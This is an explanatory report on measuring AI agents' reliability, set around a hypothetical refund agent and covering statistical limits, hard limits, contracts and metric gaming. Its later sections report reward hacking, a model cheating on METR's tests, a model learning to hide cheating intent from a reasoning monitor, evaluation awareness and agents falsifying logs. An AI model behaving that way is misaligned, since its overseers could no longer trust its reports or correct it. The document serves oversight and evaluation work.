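After 20,000 runs without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. At that rate, the retailer would expect about three incidents every 28 days. To show the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million clean runs, which would take the refund agent eleven and a half years. A single incident in that time would raise the number of runs required to about 4.7 million.

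Deliberate attacks make the calculation even less useful. The formula assumes that future emails are random draws from the same mixture as past ones, but an attacker chooses an email because it works. Zhao therefore argues that a low average failure rate does not establish safety or security.

### Correlated failures and model updates

Both the error budget and the 3/*n* rule become unreliable when failures are linked. An agent might have 20 failures in each of three periods and 340 in the fourth, after a change to the order format. Its average is 100 per period, but it met its objective comfortably three times and then missed it badly. No alert based on the first three periods could have predicted the fourth.

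Linked runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of related observations and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 20,000 runs come in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 20,000/10.9, or 1,835, independent runs. A record with no incidents then puts an upper limit on the rate of only roughly 1 in 600. The correction is approximate, and with no incidents to study, the retailer has to guess the correlation.

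Agents can also pass failures on to one another. Telukunta and colleagues use *k* for the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* stays below 1, one original failure leads to 1/(1 − *k*) failures in total, which is five at *k* = 0.8 and 20 at *k* = 0.95. A wrong note in a memory that several agents share could spread a mistake this way. A second agent that checks the first may offer little protection if both run on the same model. Two checks that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000 if they were independent, but one in 100 if they missed the same errors.

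A model update can make the earlier record obsolete. If the provider changes the model every 28 days, the retailer never has more than about 20,000 runs on one version, so it can't get below the limit of 1 in 6,700 however many years it operates. It could carry over some of the old evidence if it had good reason to believe the new version was at least as safe, but the GAIA results show that a newer, more accurate model isn't always more reliable.

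The retailer can reduce the damage by staying on one model version where the provider allows it and giving a new version a small share of the work first. If the new version handles 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 0.5% would produce about five failures. Twenty failures would be a clear reason to stop, but even with only five, the new version could still cause rare, severe harm.

### Hard limits

For severe harm, the retailer should make the action impossible or cap its cost instead of setting a permitted rate. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce rules such as these:

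- The total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid.
- Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.
- The agent can't read any customer's record except the one for the current case.
- All refunds stop when the day's total reaches $100,000.

The daily cap limits how much the retailer can lose through refunds in a day, even though the retailer doesn't know how likely it is to lose that much. The retailer can rely on a rule that an engineer can test in an afternoon instead of an estimate that would need millions of runs.

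A hard limit differs from the 100% target that Google warns against because software blocks the action, rather than the team measuring failures and trying to have none. A single breach therefore means that the block is faulty, and the retailer should stop the agent and investigate, however much of the error budget remains.

Hard limits can delay legitimate actions and miss some kinds of harm. If a faulty kettle leads to a recall, the daily cap could hold up thousands of legitimate refunds, and the retailer should count these delays against its ordinary budget. A limit covers only harm that someone anticipated and that code can recognise. None of the four rules would stop the agent from sending a customer dangerous advice about a damaged appliance. To prevent that kind of harm, the retailer has to restrict what the agent may write about or have an employee read the message first.

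### Putting the objective in a contract

An independent seller who pays for wrong refunds may want the retailer's objectives in a contract. *AgentSLA* (2025) proposes a computer language for writing service-level agreements about AI agents. Its abstract syntax defines the parts of an agreement and how they fit together. Its concrete syntax, which defines how people and programs write those parts down, uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, so that agreements can work with the protocols agents use to communicate, such as A2A.

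Software can process an agreement in this format more easily than one in ordinary prose. For example, a company choosing between two refund agents could have a program compare their promised success rates and response times. Programs can also read the completion contracts that Orzechowski and colleagues tested, but each of those covers a single run. An agreement about the service as a whole covers thousands of runs, so the parties also have to agree on how to combine the results.

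The hardest terms to agree on are the same in any format. If the contract promises 99.5% correct refunds and the retailer grades them with its own judge model, the seller can't check the figure. The contract should name the payments ledger as the record of what was paid, set the size of the random sample, and state who grades it. As in Zhao's proposed record of a reliability claim, it should also state which version of the service the promise covers and which changes require a new assessment. Otherwise the retailer could replace the model the day after signing and still rely on the old results.

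## How monitoring metrics are gamed or mislead about safety

Once a contract ties money to the refund agent's success rate, the retailer's staff have a reason to raise that rate, whether by improving the agent or by changing what they count. The agent can also learn to score well without doing the task. Even when the rate is accurate, readers can misunderstand what it measures. These problems need different remedies. For example, a rule against changing definitions won't stop an agent that has learned to exploit its grader.

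### Raising the number without changing the agent

Suppose the refund agent's objective is 99.5%, and 400 of its 20,000 runs fail in one 28-day period. In 150 of them, the agent runs out of time and the customer gets no answer. Another 130 stop with an error, and the harness starts a second run that succeeds. The other 120 pay the wrong amount, 70 of them by $20 or less.

| Counting rule | Failures | Runs counted | Success rate |
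|---|---|---|---|
| Count every run | 400 | 20,000 | 98.0% |
| Leave out timeouts | 250 | 19,850 | 98.7% |
| Also treat a failed run and its successful retry as one run | 120 | 19,720 | 99.4% |
| Also ignore errors of $20 or less when counting incidents | 50 | 19,720 | 99.7% |

The retailer now meets its objective, although no customer's experience has changed. Each change is defensible. The model provider may have caused the timeouts, a customer whose retry worked did get her money, and a $3 error matters less than a $100 one.

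But the new rules also change staff incentives. If timeouts don't count, a shorter time limit will exclude more of the hard cases, and the success rate can rise while fewer customers get an answer. If a successful retry erases the earlier failure, nobody has to find out why 130 runs stopped. If a run stops just after sending a payment, the retry could then send a second one.

### California's disengagement reports

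Self-driving cars provide a documented precedent. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing them to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often the automation had disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a case where the technology failed or where safety required someone to take over or switch it off.

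Companies applied the definition of a disengagement differently. According to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, Cruise listed only disengagements from what it called "planned tests". Nissan left out disengagements that started or finished a drive, while Nvidia included them.

Apple changed which self-driving disengagements it counted partway through its testing. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reports that from April 2017 to June 2018, Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles with 76,557 disengagements, or about three per mile. From July 2018, Apple counted only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The new rate looks more than 6,000 times better. Apple's software may also have improved, but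 these figures can't show by how much.

The original measure also penalised caution. Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its abilities, such as roadworks or an emergency vehicle. A company that told its drivers to wait longer would have reported fewer disengagements while taking more risk. Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who pointed out that a company could also look good by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere.

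In February 2026, the California DMV stated in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* that disengagement reports weren't designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out simulations, testing in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which is the permit for commercial service. On April 28, 2026, the state approved new rules that drop the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

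Companies must instead report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic, hard braking during testing, crashes and total miles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages.

Some of the new measures leave less room for interpretation. A braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. An engineer can check that against sensor data. But a system failure counts only if a test driver took over because of a malfunction, so the company still has to judge why the driver acted. Companies and other stakeholders had asked for this narrower measure to avoid reporting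 routine takeovers.

The requirement to report miles lets researchers calculate crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that they could previously do this for Waymo, which volunteered its mileage, but not for companies that withheld theirs. Comparing those rates with human drivers' remains difficult because people fail to report about half of their crashes.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

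In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A score can overstate an agent's reliability without any cheating. Suppose the retailer writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, tests each on 500 runs and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 versions have a true success rate of 97%, the winner will typically score a little over 98% by luck alone. The retailer can correct this by testing the winner again on new runs.

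Training puts much more pressure on a metric. A developer scores a model's attempts automatically and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns the score in a way the developer didn't intend. If a developer rewarded a refund agent whenever the customer didn't complain, the agent could learn to overpay, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain. It could learn this without any wish to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

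METR (2026) found so much cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't measure the model reliably. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

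| How METR scored the detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The three estimates are for the same model, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

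METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Publishing all three results was still more useful than choosing one, because readers can see how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

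### Training against a monitor

Developers may want to penalise a model when its written reasoning shows a plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A second model monitored its reasoning and lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat. The trained model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning, so the monitor raised fewer alarms.

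OpenAI aims to hide models' written reasoning from the automated graders that set rewards during training, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors. But in 2026 it disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that accidentally grading the model's reasoning would otherwise have caused. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training.

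The remaining doubt is whether training suppressed rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those runs and the grader marked it down each time. That would affect only about 15 runs per million (the review's own figure is ten times too high), so average scores would hardly change. In a very large training process, however, it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer considers this plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%. According to the review, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three models.

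A retailer that rents its model can make a milder version of this mistake. If its engineers keep rewriting the agent's instructions until a monitor that checks the reasoning text stops raising alarms, they are selecting for text that doesn't trigger the monitor. They should judge the new instructions by the refunds the agent pays, which the monitor doesn't score.

### Models that recognise a test

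A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that detected evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Such measurements usually depend on what a model writes, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no comparable rate.

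A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, because the tester can no longer assume that it would act the same way with real customers. Recognition doesn't prove that the model would behave worse outside the test, however. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, test situations that tempt a model to misbehave, might make the model better at recognising them.

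### High averages and falling alert counts

An average can hide the failures that matter most, even when nobody has manipulated the metric and the agent hasn't learned to satisfy it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that get the same score for a task, though one fails because of a small syntax error and the other fails by deleting an entire branch of a project.

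In a simulated airline customer service test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally likely to complete a task correctly on all five attempts. But in 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for something the airline's policy didn't allow, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. These are older models and few tasks, so the exact ratio matters less than that the usual score didn't show a difference that would matter to, for example, a retailer whose customers often argue about refunds.

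Alert counts are ambiguous in another way. Leaving false alarms aside,

alerts = violations × detection rate.

If a monitor that catches 80% of violations raised 80 true alerts last month, the agent committed about 100 violations. If it raises 40 this month, the agent may have halved its violations to 50, or it may still have committed 100 while the monitor caught only 40% of them. A manager who sees only the alert count can't tell which. Concealment could lower the count, as in Gans and Holden's model of audits, and so could a new AI model that writes down less of its reasoning.

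METR was somewhat reassured that the faults of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring detected them. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to evade detection. That worry is reasonable, but if it were the whole test, no developer could ever produce reassuring evidence. A fall in alerts would be better evidence of improvement if the developer could also show that its monitor still detected the same share of violations.

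### Approvals given by habit

The retailer might report that employees approved every refund above $200. Even if the record is complete and the figure is correct, the auditor doesn't know whether the employees read what they approved.

The most detailed published figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

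An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

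An automated check of the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%) but missed six that people had caught. Adding human review of every command would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, which now uses the automated check by default for many customers. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their work. But an effect this large probably wouldn't disappear entirely. The retailer could ask employees for fewer approvals and give them more to examine in each. The higher rejection rate for plans is consistent with that advice, although users may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

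### Remedies and what they cost

The retailer can start by having someone outside the agent's team calculate the indicator. Its finance department could compute the success rate from the payments ledger and order records, using a program that neither the agent nor its engineers can edit. This slows legitimate corrections, and the finance staff will understand the agent less well than the engineers do. It also doesn't help if the agreed definition was poor from the start.

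The retailer could address the problem of how the success rate is defined by publishing its exclusion rules. Before each period, it would state how it counts timeouts, retries and small errors, and afterwards it would report the success rate with and without the exclusions. In the example above, a seller would see both 98.0% and 99.7%. The drawback is some rigidity. If the payments company has an unforeseen six-hour outage, the retailer has to accept a bad number and explain it.

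Experts who review randomly chosen runs can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to define. Reviewing 500 runs at five minutes each takes about 42 hours every period. With a sample that small, the retailer probably won't find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

The retailer can check whether a monitor still works by planting test cases with known faults, as Anthropic did with its testers. Suppose the monitor catches 40 of 50 planted violations. Its detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If it also raised 40 true alerts about real runs, and the planted cases were as hard to detect as the real ones, there were probably between 45 and 60 real violations.

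That condition is hard to meet because people can plant only faults they have imagined. The cases also lose their value once engineers tune the monitor on them. In another test, Anthropic improved its automated check using attacks that Apollo Research had disclosed, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The retailer would need a similar reserve of unseen cases and must keep them away from live payments.

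Paired metrics make it harder to improve one number at the expense of another. The retailer could report its success rate beside the share of customers who got no answer, its alert count beside the detection rate, and its approvals beside the share of planted errors that employees caught. An agent's team could still game both metrics in a pair, but that would usually take more work. The disadvantage is that the two metrics can support different conclusions, and a manager who wants a single answer has to decide which one matters more.

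### The case for reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no score is credible unless someone also analyses the logs behind it. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline test, including some where the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. After they removed those 25 tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They had looked for faults partly among tasks that nearly every model failed, so removing the faulty ones was likely to raise the score. But they checked each task by hand, and a task with a wrong official answer shouldn't count, whatever its effect on the average.

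Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections:

- Testers could design better tests instead. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.
- Only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. They reply that a test has to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there or may do damage.
- The language models that read long logs make mistakes of their own. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than doing the whole task, and that people should check the labels on a separate sample.

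The reply to the first objection is convincing. METR, for example, had to examine the runs to learn that its estimate depended on cheating. The reply about readers' mistakes is weaker, given how often judge models pass failed runs. Agents can also falsify what reaches the log, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis isn't sufficient and that it takes time and money, and they suggest fitting the effort to the purpose. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database needs a search that misses as little as possible, and can check the few hits by hand. Someone estimating how often a behaviour causes failure has to control both missed cases and false alarms.

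*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise begins with the purpose of the analysis, which may be to check that a test worked as intended. The retailer could reasonably start by reading all the runs that its counting rules exclude, since its success rate gives no information about them.

### Whether an imperfect metric is better than none

Even a flawed count of incidents can give a regulator more information than no count. Before California required reports of self-driving cars that had stopped in traffic, the DMV learned of these incidents only from social media and news stories, according to the California State Assembly. It probably heard about only a fraction of them, since many happened late at night when few people were around.

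Smith called comparisons of disengagement rates "worse than meaningless" because they rewarded companies for avoiding difficult tests. A bad metric can do more harm than no metric when money or permission depends on it. The same metric is much less dangerous if people use it only to decide where to look. When timeouts rise, the retailer could read some of the runs that timed out, without paying anyone a bonus for bringing the number down.
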